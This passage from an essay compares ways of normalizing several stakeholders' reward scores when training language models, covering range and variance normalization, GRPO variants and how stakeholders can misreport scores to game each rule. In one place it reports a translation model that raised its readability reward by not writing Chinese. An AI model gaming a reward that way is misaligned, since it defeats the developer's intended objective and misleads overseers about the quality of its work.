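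- The third distance is the largest single difference. The nearest indifferent function is halfway between the extremes and the distance is half the range, which gives range normalization.

One objection is that choosing Euclidean distance begs the question. Anyone who doubts that variance is the right measure of influence will also doubt Euclidean distance, because it is just a multiple of the square root of the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct for this space" and that there are infinitely many alternatives. They note that it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions equally. But fairness between options seems to require only that relabelling the options changes nothing, and all three distances meet that condition. This argument rules out unit-sum normalization but leaves the choice between range and variance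 open.

### The effect of a little extra weight

Their second definition is based on voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. They ask what a theory would gain from a tiny increase in its credence if nobody knew how the rest of the credence was divided.

Suppose a stakeholder's normalized score is higher for option $x$ than for option $y$ by $d$. Giving this stakeholder a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ raises the total for $x$ relative to $y$ by about $\varepsilon d$, which changes the winner only if $y$ was ahead by less than that. If the lead is equally likely to take any small value, the chance of changing the winner is proportional to $\varepsilon d$. Summed over all pairs of options, this chance is proportional to the stakeholder's mean absolute difference, the average gap between two of their scores. Equalizing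 stakeholders' chances of being decisive therefore means equalizing their mean absolute differences.

But stakeholders care about how much better the new winner is, as well as whether they changed it. The chance of flipping a pair is proportional to the gap $d$, and the improvement from flipping it is $d$, so the expected gain is proportional to $d^2$. The average of $d^2$ over all pairs is proportional to the variance, so equalizing the expected gain yields variance normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural, and because the Euclidean argument also leads to variance, they tentatively conclude that it is the best method of this kind.

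The table applies each measure to the 0-to-1 scores in the running example. The ratio is the weight of stakeholder 2's points relative to stakeholder 1's.

| Measure equalized | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Ratio | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | A |
| Total (unit-sum) | 2 | 1.7 | 1.18 | C |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.58 | 0.46 | 1.26 | C |
| Standard deviation | 0.452 | 0.356 | 1.27 | C |
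| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.46 | C |

The voting-power argument is the better of the two against range normalization, since neither version of it leads to that method. However, it measures the gain $d$ in units that the normalization itself creates, so it shows only that variance normalization is consistent with its own idea of equal gains, not that people really gain equally. The proof also assumes that, before anybody knows the credences, every option is equally likely to win, which is unrealistic for a language model. Many possible responses are gibberish that every stakeholder scores near the bottom. They will never win, so the gap between gibberish and a good response never decides the outcome, but that gap still adds to everybody's variance.

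Other formal properties favour range normalization. Variance normalization violates Dhillon and Mertens's axiom about redundant options because variance depends on the middle scores. When option F changes from a copy of E to the equivalent of a coin flip between C and E, the ratio of weights in the example rises from 1.26 to 1.31. This doesn't change the winner, but it would in a closer contest. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes earlier joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on five methods, including range and variance. Range normalization was the only one unaffected by adding duplicates of existing options, though according to the post no method was clearly superior in every way.

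### From moral theories to people

The mathematics applies to any set of numerical scores. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) credits both results to a manuscript by Cotton-Barratt on aggregating preferences, although the problem of moral uncertainty prompted them. But the reasons for giving people equal say differ from the reasons for giving theories equal say.

The arguments for equal say are in one respect stronger for people than for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps its scores should reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this where theories are comparable, and defend equal say only where there is no fact about how they compare. With people, a developer can appeal to fairness even if comparisons are possible. Cotton-Barratt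 and colleagues mention a person whose extreme preferences would dominate every social decision, and suggest that one might scale those preferences down because the influence is unfair.

The intuition about bipolar preferences is weaker for people. Sophie's absolutist theory looks fanatical, but a person can have such preferences for ordinary reasons. A blind user might find half of a model's possible responses readable with a screen reader and the other half useless. Variance normalization would give this user less weight per point than a user who has one favourite response, dislikes another, and is nearly indifferent between the rest. The justification is that the blind user has a lot at stake in many more choices, so equal influence overall means less influence in each. I doubt many people would find this fair to the blind user, whose need is just as great in each of those choices.

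People may also disagree about which options are likely to come up, whereas one person's moral theories all share that person's credences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that combining people's preferences already requires a fixed set of probabilities, because otherwise social preferences can't be both coherent and consistent with the Pareto principle. The disagreement is a minor difficulty for a developer, who chooses the reference set and can use the same one for everybody.

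The biggest difference between stakeholders and moral theories is that stakeholders can lie. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss tactical voting as a problem for moral uncertainty because theories aren't agents and can't conceal their scores. The arguments for equal say therefore assume truthful scores, which a developer can't take for granted. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is closer to the developer's situation because it studies artificial agents that combine several moral theories, and the theories vote tactically in one of its schemes. The paper attributes that scheme's occasional failures to compromise or respond to stakes to tactical voting. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, a form of variance normalization emerges if each theory may choose only the unit and zero of its scores. Human stakeholders can also misreport the spacing between their scores,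 and variance normalization gives them a reason to flatten their reports.

### Unequal stakes

Like range normalization, variance normalization ignores how much each stakeholder has at stake.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that ignoring stakes can make a series of decisions worse by everybody's standards. His example is about moral theories, but the arithmetic also works for two stakeholders who face two decisions. In the first, Up gives stakeholder 1 a score of 5 and stakeholder 2 a score of 1, while Down gives both 4. The second decision swaps the stakeholders' scores. Suppose the developer gives 51% of the weight to whichever stakeholder prefers Up, perhaps because the topic concerns them slightly more.

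With two options, normalizing within each decision gives both stakeholders the same gap, so Up wins both times with 51%. Each stakeholder ends up with 5 + 1 = 6, but would have got 8 if Down had been chosen twice. Because both are worse off, we can see the loss without comparing their scores. In Gustafsson's version, credence shifts by an amount $\epsilon$ towards the theory that prefers Up, and the expected value of Up is $3 + 4\epsilon$ under both theories, compared with 4 for Down. Up is therefore worse for any shift below 1/4. The same happens under range normalization.

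Measuring each stakeholder's spread over both decisions together would fix this example. Both stakeholders would have the same standard deviation, so the loss of 3 would outweigh the gain of 1. But this wouldn't help if one of them cared less about everything. After normalization, somebody who slightly prefers shorter answers would still have the same total spread as somebody whose safety depends on the answers.

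A related problem arises in training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, shows that this gives each group of samples an implicit weight of $1/\sigma$. The paper says the weighting is useful for a single objective such as mathematical reasoning. With several objectives it can distort training, because the original reward scales may encode priorities. If a designer makes the penalty for a collision much larger than the penalty for a rough ride, dividing by the standard deviation can erase the difference. By contrast, *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes several objectives to prevent imbalances of scale. The right approach depends on whether the sizes of the rewards carry information, and the developer usually can't tell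 whether stakeholders' reported rewards do.

### Noise from nearly indifferent stakeholders

Variance normalization divides a stakeholder's scores by a smaller number the closer the stakeholder is to indifference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a theory's scores unchanged if it is exactly indifferent, but a noisy reward model rarely returns exact ties.

Suppose a third stakeholder joins the running example and is indifferent, with a true score of 5 for everything. The reward model returns 5.01, 4.99, 5.00, 4.98 and 5.02 for A to E. The standard deviation is 0.014, so the normalized scores are 0.71, −0.71, 0, −1.41 and 1.41. A's total rises from 0.93 to 1.64 while C's stays at 1.19, so an error of 0.01 in an indifferent stakeholder's score changes the winner from C to A.

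Range normalization also magnifies noise, but less so when there are many options. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range of 1,000 scores is typically about 6.5 standard deviations. The indifferent stakeholder's normalized scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with up to 0.5 for somebody with bipolar preferences. Variance normalization would give both stakeholders' scores the same standard deviation.

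Other measures of spread don't solve the problem. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. It found this more useful than the standard deviation because large penalties for fatal failures, such as a robot falling over, produce outliers. But the interquartile range can be close to zero even when a stakeholder has strong views about a few options. It can also shift weights a lot. In the running example it is 0.9 for stakeholder 1 and 0.3 for stakeholder 2, so stakeholder 2's points would count three times as much as stakeholder 1's.

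GRPO has a simpler safeguard. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives GRPO's divisor as the standard deviation plus a small positive constant. If the developer normalizes the raw scores in the three-stakeholder example with 0.1 added to every divisor, the third stakeholder's score for A falls from 0.71 to 0.09 and C wins again.

The constant doesn't change with a stakeholder's choice of unit, so a stakeholder could gain influence by inflating its scores, which is the problem normalization was supposed to remove. If the third stakeholder's scores and their errors were 100 times larger, the standard deviation would be 1.4, the extra 0.1 would hardly matter, and A would win. The developer could instead estimate the noise in each stakeholder's scores from repeated labels and add a multiple of that estimate to the divisor. Inflating the scores would no longer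 help, because the estimate would grow in proportion, but a stakeholder could still make the estimate smaller by labelling more consistently.

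## Choosing the options over which scales are measured

The range and standard deviation of a stakeholder's rewards depend on the reference set, so anyone who can add options to it can change the winner without reporting false scores. That includes the developer and any stakeholder who is allowed to propose candidate responses or write the prompts that produce them.

### Adding options

Suppose somebody adds option F to the running example. Stakeholder 1 hates it and scores it −10, while stakeholder 2 scores it 0, the same as E. Stakeholder 1's range doubles from 10 to 20, and range normalization now gives these scores:

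| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.55 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding F makes C win by 1.55 to 1.2, whereas A won by 1.2 to 1.1 without it. Nobody would choose F, and it affects the result only by halving the gap between stakeholder 1's scores for A and C, from 0.9 to 0.45, while stakeholder 2's gap stays at 0.8. Any score below −1.25 for F would have been enough to make C win. Dhillon and Mertens's weakened independence axiom doesn't rule out this change of winner, because F is worse for stakeholder 1 than any lottery over the other options and so isn't redundant.

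Stakeholder 2 therefore gains by proposing an option that stakeholder 1 finds terrible. Stakeholder 1 can respond by adding an option that stakeholder 2 scores below about −78, which would make A win again. The rule lets them keep making worse and worse proposals.

Duplicates don't change the range, since a copy can't be better than the best option or worse than the worst, but they do change the standard deviation. Adding a second copy of C lowers stakeholder 1's standard deviation from 4.52 to 4.27 raw points and raises stakeholder 2's from 35.6 to 40.7. Moving from A to C now lowers stakeholder 1's normalized reward by 9/4.27 = 2.11 and raises stakeholder 2's by only 80/40.7 = 1.96, so A wins under variance normalization. Before the copy was added, the loss was 1.99 and the gain was 2.25, so C won.

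Copying C hurts C because it reduces the weight of stakeholder 2, who strongly favors C. A copy raises a stakeholder's standard deviation if the option's score is more than about one standard deviation from that stakeholder's mean, and lowers it otherwise. (The exact threshold with $n$ options is $\sqrt{(n+1)/n}$, or 1.10 for five.) C is 1.86 standard deviations above stakeholder 2's mean but only 0.66 below stakeholder 1's, so copying it raises stakeholder 2's standard deviation and lowers stakeholder 1's. Copying A has the opposite effect and roughly doubles C's lead, from 0.26 to 0.51. Stakeholder 1, who wants A, therefore has an incentive to submit copies of C. Deleting exact copies wouldn't prevent this, because a light paraphrase of C would get nearly the same scores.

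Variance normalization also reacts to new extremes. Adding F instead of a copy of C would increase C's lead from 0.26 to 0.94.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a subtler kind of duplication, in which the options are whole policies. Suppose a model faces medical and legal questions equally often, and the developer splits the medical questions into two equal groups by an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the ink on a scanned form. This adds policies that treat the two groups differently. The best and worst policies are worth as much as before, so no range changes. But policies that answer one group well and the other badly get middling scores. If every policy counts equally, the standard deviation of rewards for a stakeholder who cares only about medical questions falls by 29%, and variance normalization raises that stakeholder's weight by 41%. The post calls this a big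 worry, since any real situation has endless irrelevant details.

A commenter on the post favours variance for a practical reason. Listing every possible policy is often impossible, and an adversary may exploit how they are listed, so a good method should work on a sample. The range keeps growing as the sample grows, whereas the standard deviation usually stabilizes. For example, a sample of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a disaster that occurs once in a thousand responses.

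Another suggestion in the comments is to measure variance over the favourite policies of the theories involved, instead of over all policies equally. For stakeholders, the reference set would contain only each one's favourite option. F would have no effect because it is nobody's favourite. With only two stakeholders, however, their favourites would always tie, because the normalized gap between the two options would be the same size for both stakeholders.

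Another way to avoid a reference set of options is to normalize feature weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* scales each stakeholder's list of weights to a Euclidean length of 1, so new options can't change anybody's scale, but changing the list of features can. Suppose somebody lists one feature twice, and a stakeholder who cares about nothing else splits their weight evenly between the two entries. An improvement in that feature then raises the stakeholder's score by 1.41 instead of 1. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would avoid this particular problem.

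### Narrow and broad measurement

A reference set can cover one decision or many. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues borrow Amartya Sen's terms "narrow" for methods that normalize separately within each decision and "broad" for methods that use one scale for all the decisions that may arise. For a language model, a decision is roughly a prompt, so a narrow method measures each stakeholder's scale over the candidate responses to one prompt, while a broad method measures it over the responses to many prompts.

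The broad version that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer averages the range (or variance) over all the sets of options the decision-maker might face, giving more weight to the more likely sets. Averaging also makes it harder to gain from adding options. If stakeholder 1's range is 10 on each of 1,000 equally likely prompts, and F appears among the responses to one of them, the average range rises only to 10.01. Anyone who wanted to weaken stakeholder 1 would have to add terrible options to a large share of the prompts.

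Narrow methods can produce cycles, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove it with a small example. Their proof is about moral theories, but it works in the same way for three stakeholders with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stakeholder 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only X and Y are available, a narrow method gives every stakeholder the same gap between them, whatever the original gap was. The choice becomes a weighted majority vote:

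- Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, because stakeholders 1 and 3 prefer it.
- Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, because stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer it.
- X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, because stakeholders 2 and 3 prefer it.

This is the voting paradox that Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century, and equal weights would produce it too. A broad method would measure the scales over all three options, where everybody's scores have the same range and variance. The weighted totals of the raw scores would be 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 1.1 for Z, so the method would choose Z over Y, Y over X, and Z over X.

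Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to the fact that only broad methods let some decisions matter more than others under a given theory. Whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a lot to a Kantian, but a narrow method gives both the same stake in the decision.

In an invented example, two stakeholders disagree about which of two responses is better on each of two prompts. On the first prompt, the gap between the responses is 90 points for stakeholder 1 and 10 for stakeholder 2, and on the second it is the reverse. Under a narrow method, both prompts are ties. A broad method divides each stakeholder's rewards by their average range across the prompts, which is 50, so the gaps become 1.8 and 0.2 and each stakeholder wins the decision they care about more. Both are better off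 than if coin flips had settled the ties. The loss in Gustafsson's example of Up and Down has the same cause.

Broad methods are harder to apply. A person making one decision can usually tell which available option a theory ranks worst, but may have little idea where the available options lie among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this drawback because they want a criterion for what is right, and they leave open which procedure people should follow.

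A developer needs a procedure but can automate much of the work, since a reward model can score a large stored collection of responses. Deciding what goes into the collection is harder. If half the prompts are about software, a stakeholder with strong views on software will have a large spread and get less weight per point. If software prompts are rare, the same stakeholder will get more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues face the same problem and propose using the probabilities that the decision-maker held before learning anything. Otherwise the scale would change as the decision-maker learned, and they might choose an option while knowing they would later wish they had chosen another. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is probably to finalize the collection before training starts and before stakeholders can contribute to it.

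### Normalizing several rewards during training

Most recent methods for training a language model on several rewards measure scales over a narrow set of options. They build on GRPO, which normalizes rewards within a group of responses to one prompt. Each response's normalized reward is called its advantage, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the response. When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up for each response and normalize only the total. This divides every reward by the same number, which does not balance them.

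*MO-GRPO* measures the resulting imbalance by the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the smaller spread has little effect on training. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding them up, which makes both correlations 0.71. This is variance normalization with the responses to one prompt as the reference set.

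*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) uses the same per-reward step, then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together. The batch step keeps the size of updates stable without changing the balance between rewards. The per-reward step is meant to preserve information that ordinary GRPO loses. With two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1, GRPO gives a response that beats the other on both rewards an advantage of 0.71, the same as if it had won on one and tied on the other. Under GDPO, before the batch step, it gets 1.41 for winning on both and 0.71 for winning on one and tying on the other.

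The measured benefits vary a great deal. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, provide a later comparison of GRPO and GDPO on coding.

| Experiment | Measure | Rewards added first (GRPO) | Each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MO-GRPO*, translation into Chinese, Llama 3B | Outputs not in Chinese | 68.7% | 5.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for other languages | Outputs not in Chinese | 1.2% | 0.6% |
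| Liu and colleagues, tool use, Qwen 1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, Codeforces problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, four coding benchmarks, Qwen 1.5B | Average problems solved | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, four coding benchmarks, Qwen 7B | Average problems solved | 47.3% | 48.9% |

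The largest effect comes from a badly designed reward. The translation model received one reward for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability reward had the larger spread. Under GRPO, the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. Penalizing other languages fixed most of the problem without changing how the rewards were scaled.

Before training, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 29.8%, so GDPO roughly preserved it while GRPO lowered it. GDPO cut the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%, and GRPO cut it to 10.8%. On the Codeforces problems, the pass rates were level, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and slightly fewer bugs.

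CorrGRPO had the highest coding average at all four model sizes that Hu and colleagues tested. It keeps the developer's weighted sum of rewards and replaces only the shared divisor. A shared divisor can't change which response to a prompt gets the highest advantage, so these gains, if they are more than noise, must come from how strongly the model learns from some prompts relative to others.

GDPO has nevertheless spread quickly. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *Decomposer* (2026) uses it for a model that turns music into programs, on the grounds that rewards with high variance can dominate a plain sum.

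These methods also have the weaknesses of narrow measurement. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. When a method normalizes each reward separately in this way, every update becomes a majority vote among the rewards, which is the step that produces the cycle between X, Y and Z.

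Larger groups carry more information, but the result still depends on which responses the model samples. If the running example's five options are five sampled responses, C gets the highest advantage. If the model samples C twice, A gets it instead. Once the model produces only A and C, the two stakeholders' normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel, so these rewards don't push the model toward either response. A broad scale wouldn't shift like this as the model changed.

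The cancellation also affects an example from Liu and colleagues. Three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. GDPO gives each response a non-zero advantage on each reward, but the two sum to zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages here.

A narrow scale also magnifies small differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that, other things being equal, is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. *TRiMS* (2026) reports a related problem with rewards of 0 or 1. A success has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one among 16 responses, but 1 if half of them succeed. TRiMS keeps the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is a step towards broad measurement.

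*MO-GRPO* tests a broad scale more directly. The experiment estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on 2021 translation data, and kept them fixed. This prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward, and per-prompt normalization did only slightly better. The paper concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. It also warns that the statistics differ between domains in other years' data, which can make training unstable, so a developer may have to remeasure the scale when the prompts change.

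### Objectives and stakeholders

The rewards in these experiments are all objectives of one developer, such as accuracy, length and format. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes combining such objectives from combining the preferences of people, who may conflict directly and whose number and identity can vary from one query to the next. A developer who dislikes the balance between accuracy and length can change the weights and train again. With stakeholders, the developer's satisfaction with the result isn't evidence that the scale was fair. Stakeholders also have an interest in what goes into the reference set.

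A normalization that works for objectives can therefore be unsuitable for stakeholders. On an instruction-following task, *MO-GRPO* trained a model on a quality reward that favours long answers and a reward for matching a reference length. Both scores stayed close to their starting values, which *MO-GRPO* describes as the right outcome when two important rewards conflict. If the rewards belonged to two stakeholders, each might reasonably ask why the model shouldn't move towards the one who had more to gain. *MO-GRPO* lists equal weighting as a limitation when priorities differ or some reward models are less reliable.

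Equal spread within each group also doesn't guarantee equal influence on the trained model. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 made little difference under either GRPO or GDPO, and only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear change. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. If the same holds for people, a stakeholder who is easy to please would get what they want first, however the rewards are scaled.

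Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, come closer to the case of several stakeholders. Their method, P-GRPO, divides users into groups with similar preferences and keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all the rewards seen so far for each user group $p$. They show that a response's advantage is then

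$$\tilde A = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A + \frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\hat A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, and $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation for the current prompt's responses. The ratio $\sigma_G/\sigma_p$ restores the stakes that a narrow method removes. If the responses to one prompt differ twice as much as usual for that user group, the differences between their advantages double. The other term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect their order.

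On a film recommendation task, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served user groups from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Normalizing rewards within each user group in the current batch narrowed the gap about as much but raised accuracy only to 73.7%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small number of samples from rare groups. Assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) also uses information from beyond the current group of responses, with a baseline that combines a user's history with the rewards of similar users.

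Personalization is easier than choosing one response for everybody because each response has to satisfy only the user who asked for it, so P-GRPO doesn't need to add two user groups' scores for the same response. A developer who did add them could divide each group's scores by P-GRPO's running $\sigma_p$ for that group. But a group could then gain influence by keeping its $\sigma_p$ small, for example by sending many prompts on which it hardly cares what the model answers.

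## How one stakeholder can game each rule when rewards are summed

Normalization stops a stakeholder from gaining by multiplying or shifting its scores, but a stakeholder can still lie about the spacing between options, and the best lie depends on the normalization formula.

Suppose one stakeholder lies and knows everyone else's reports, which are truthful. The developer normalizes each stakeholder's scores over the five options of the running example and adds them up ($p = 1$). With truthful reports, A wins under range normalization, so stakeholder 2, who prefers C, has a reason to lie. C wins under variance and unit-sum normalization, so there stakeholder 1 has a reason to lie instead.

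### Polarized reports under range normalization

Stakeholder 2 can make C win by reporting a score of 0 for both A and B:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1, truthful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2, false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The lie lowers A's sum by 0.2 and leaves C's unchanged, so C goes from 0.1 behind A to 0.1 ahead. Stakeholder 2 could have told the truth about B and still put C ahead of A by reporting any score below 10 for A, instead of the true 20.

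Under range normalization, the reported gap between two options can't exceed 1, but a stakeholder can reach that limit for many pairs at once. A liar who wants option $x$ to win does best by giving $x$ a score of 1 and every other option 0. This gives $x$ the largest possible lead over every rival, so if $x$ still loses, no other report from this stakeholder would have made it win. A liar who knows the other reports can try this for its favourite option, then for its second favourite, and so on until one of them wins.

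Exaggeration adds most for stakeholders who care least about the choice between the two options. Stakeholder 2's honest gap between C and A was already 0.8, so lying added only 0.2. A stakeholder with an honest gap of 0.05 could raise it to 1, making it 20 times as large.

### Flattened reports under variance normalization

Variance normalization gives each stakeholder a fixed budget. The normalized scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so over $m$ options their squares must add up to $m$. Stakeholder 1's truthful scores use the budget of 5 as follows:

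| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized score | 1.33 | 1.11 | −0.66 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Squared | 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Only A and C can win here, but they account for just 2.2 of the 5 units. Stakeholder 1 spends the rest on B, D and E. If it moves those three to the middle of its scale by reporting 10, 5, 0, 5, 5, the whole budget goes to the contest between A and C:

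| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1, false | 1.58 | 0 | −1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Stakeholder 2, truthful | −0.39 | −0.68 | 1.86 | 0.17 | −0.96 |
| Sum | 1.19 | −0.68 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.96 |

A now wins because stakeholder 1's gap between A and C has grown from 1.99 to 3.16, while stakeholder 2's gap in the other direction is still 2.25. A smaller lie would also have worked. If stakeholder 1 had only lowered its score for B from 9 to 6, its gap between A and C would have been 2.26, just enough for A to win. Lowering B's score reduces the standard deviation that divides the gap, though it has no direct effect on the contest between A and C.

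A flattened report gives the largest possible gap between two options. For normalized scores $r(x)$ and $r(y)$,

$$\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr)^2 = 2\bigl(r(x)^2+r(y)^2\bigr)-\bigl(r(x)+r(y)\bigr)^2 \le 2\bigl(r(x)^2+r(y)^2\bigr) \le 2m.$$

The gap is therefore at most $\sqrt{2m}$ standard deviations. It reaches this limit only when $r(y) = -r(x)$ and every other option scores 0, as in the flattened report. A report that puts half the options at the top and half at the bottom gives a gap of only 2 standard deviations, however many options there are.

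The largest gap a stakeholder can create between two options grows with the reference set. With 200 options, a flattened report gives a gap of 20 standard deviations, so one liar could outvote nine honest opponents with half-and-half preferences. If a stakeholder's true scores are evenly spread, the average gap between two options is about 1.15 standard deviations, and flattening could multiply it by about 17. Under range normalization, the average gap would be about a third of the range, so lying could only triple it. A developer who enlarges the reference set to measure variance more reliably therefore also increases the possible gain from lying.

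Flattening removes the liar's influence over choices between the middle options. The liar loses nothing, though, by flattening options in the reference set that the rule can't choose, such as old responses in a stored collection.

### The same lie under a different rule

A lie that works under one rule can fail or backfire under another. The table shows the winner for several reports by each stakeholder, assuming the other tells the truth. Stakeholder 1 wants A and stakeholder 2 wants C.

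| Report | Range | Variance | Unit-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | A | C | C |
| Stakeholder 1: 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | A | C | A |
| Stakeholder 1: 10, 5, 0, 5, 5 | A | A | C |
| Stakeholder 1: 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A | A | A |
| Stakeholder 2: 0, 0, 100, 40, 0 | C | C | C |
| Stakeholder 2: 0, 50, 100, 50, 50 | B | B | B |
| Stakeholder 2: 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | C | C | C |

Polarizing to 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 does not work for stakeholder 1 under variance normalization. It raises the gap between A and C only from 1.99 to 2.04, still less than stakeholder 2's 2.25, so C wins by 1.04 to 0.83. Giving points to A alone works because one high score among many low ones produces a smaller standard deviation than two high scores do. The gap between A and every rival is then $m/\sqrt{m-1}$, or 2.5 for five options. This is less than the 3.16 from flattening, but it applies to all rivals at once.

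Flattening backfires for stakeholder 2 under range normalization. Reporting 0, 50, 100, 50, 50 raises its normalized score for B from 0.1 to 0.5. Stakeholder 1 gives B 0.9, so B wins with 1.4, ahead of C with 1.1 and A with 1.0. If stakeholder 2 had reported honestly, A would have won, and stakeholder 2 values A at 20 and B at only 10.

The same report would also make B win under variance normalization, where stakeholder 2 had no reason to lie. Flattening worked for stakeholder 1 because stakeholder 2 likes none of the other options enough for one of them to win. Stakeholder 2 has to keep both A and B from winning, so it can't safely move B to the middle.

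Under unit-sum normalization, the best way to elect an option is to give it all the points. If stakeholder 1 does this for A, it gives A a lead of 1 over every other option, compared with a lead of 0.45 over C when it reports truthfully, and A wins by 1.12 to 0.59. Unlike under range normalization, any points stakeholder 1 gives B reduce its score for A. The report 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 still makes A win, but only by 0.62 to 0.59. Flattening also wastes points, since it gives 60% of the total to B, D and E.

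### Invented and hidden extremes

Although normalization cancels a uniform stretch, changing a single extreme score does matter, often in the opposite direction from what a liar might expect.

Suppose stakeholder 2 exaggerates its dislike of E by scoring it −100 instead of 0. This doubles its range, so range normalization changes its scores to 0.6, 0.55, 1, 0.7 and 0. The gap between C and A falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and A wins by 1.6 to 1.1. B also overtakes C. Stakeholder 2 now has less influence on the choice between A and C because it exaggerated its dislike of an option that couldn't win. Exaggeration helps only if the extreme score is for an option in contention.

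Hiding a real extreme has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, adding option F, which stakeholder 1 scores at −10, made C win under range normalization. If stakeholder 1 reports 0 for F, claiming it is no worse than E, its range returns to 10 and A wins by 1.2 to 1.1. Stakeholder 2 gives F the lowest possible score, so F stays at the bottom.

Under variance normalization, stakeholder 1 gains the most from misreporting F by giving it a middling score. With honest reports, C leads A by 0.94. Reporting 0 for F cuts the lead to 0.24, and reporting 4, the mean of stakeholder 1's other scores, cuts it to 0.11. To make A win, stakeholder 1 would also have to move its score for another option, such as B, towards the middle.

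This incentive is worrying if a developer wants to learn which responses people find intolerable. A stakeholder who expects a terrible response to lose anyway gains influence by understating how bad they find it.

### What the liar has to know

These lies assume that the liar knows how everybody else scored the options. With less information, the liar has to guess which options will be close to winning. A model from voting theory, which Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, use for large elections, makes the guess precise. Let $q_{xy}$ be the chance that $x$ and $y$ are nearly tied for first place. As in the voting-power argument, the chance that a report changes the winner from one to the other is proportional to $q_{xy}$ times the reported gap, and the benefit is the true gap. If $r$ is the report and $u$ the true reward function, the expected gain is proportional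 to

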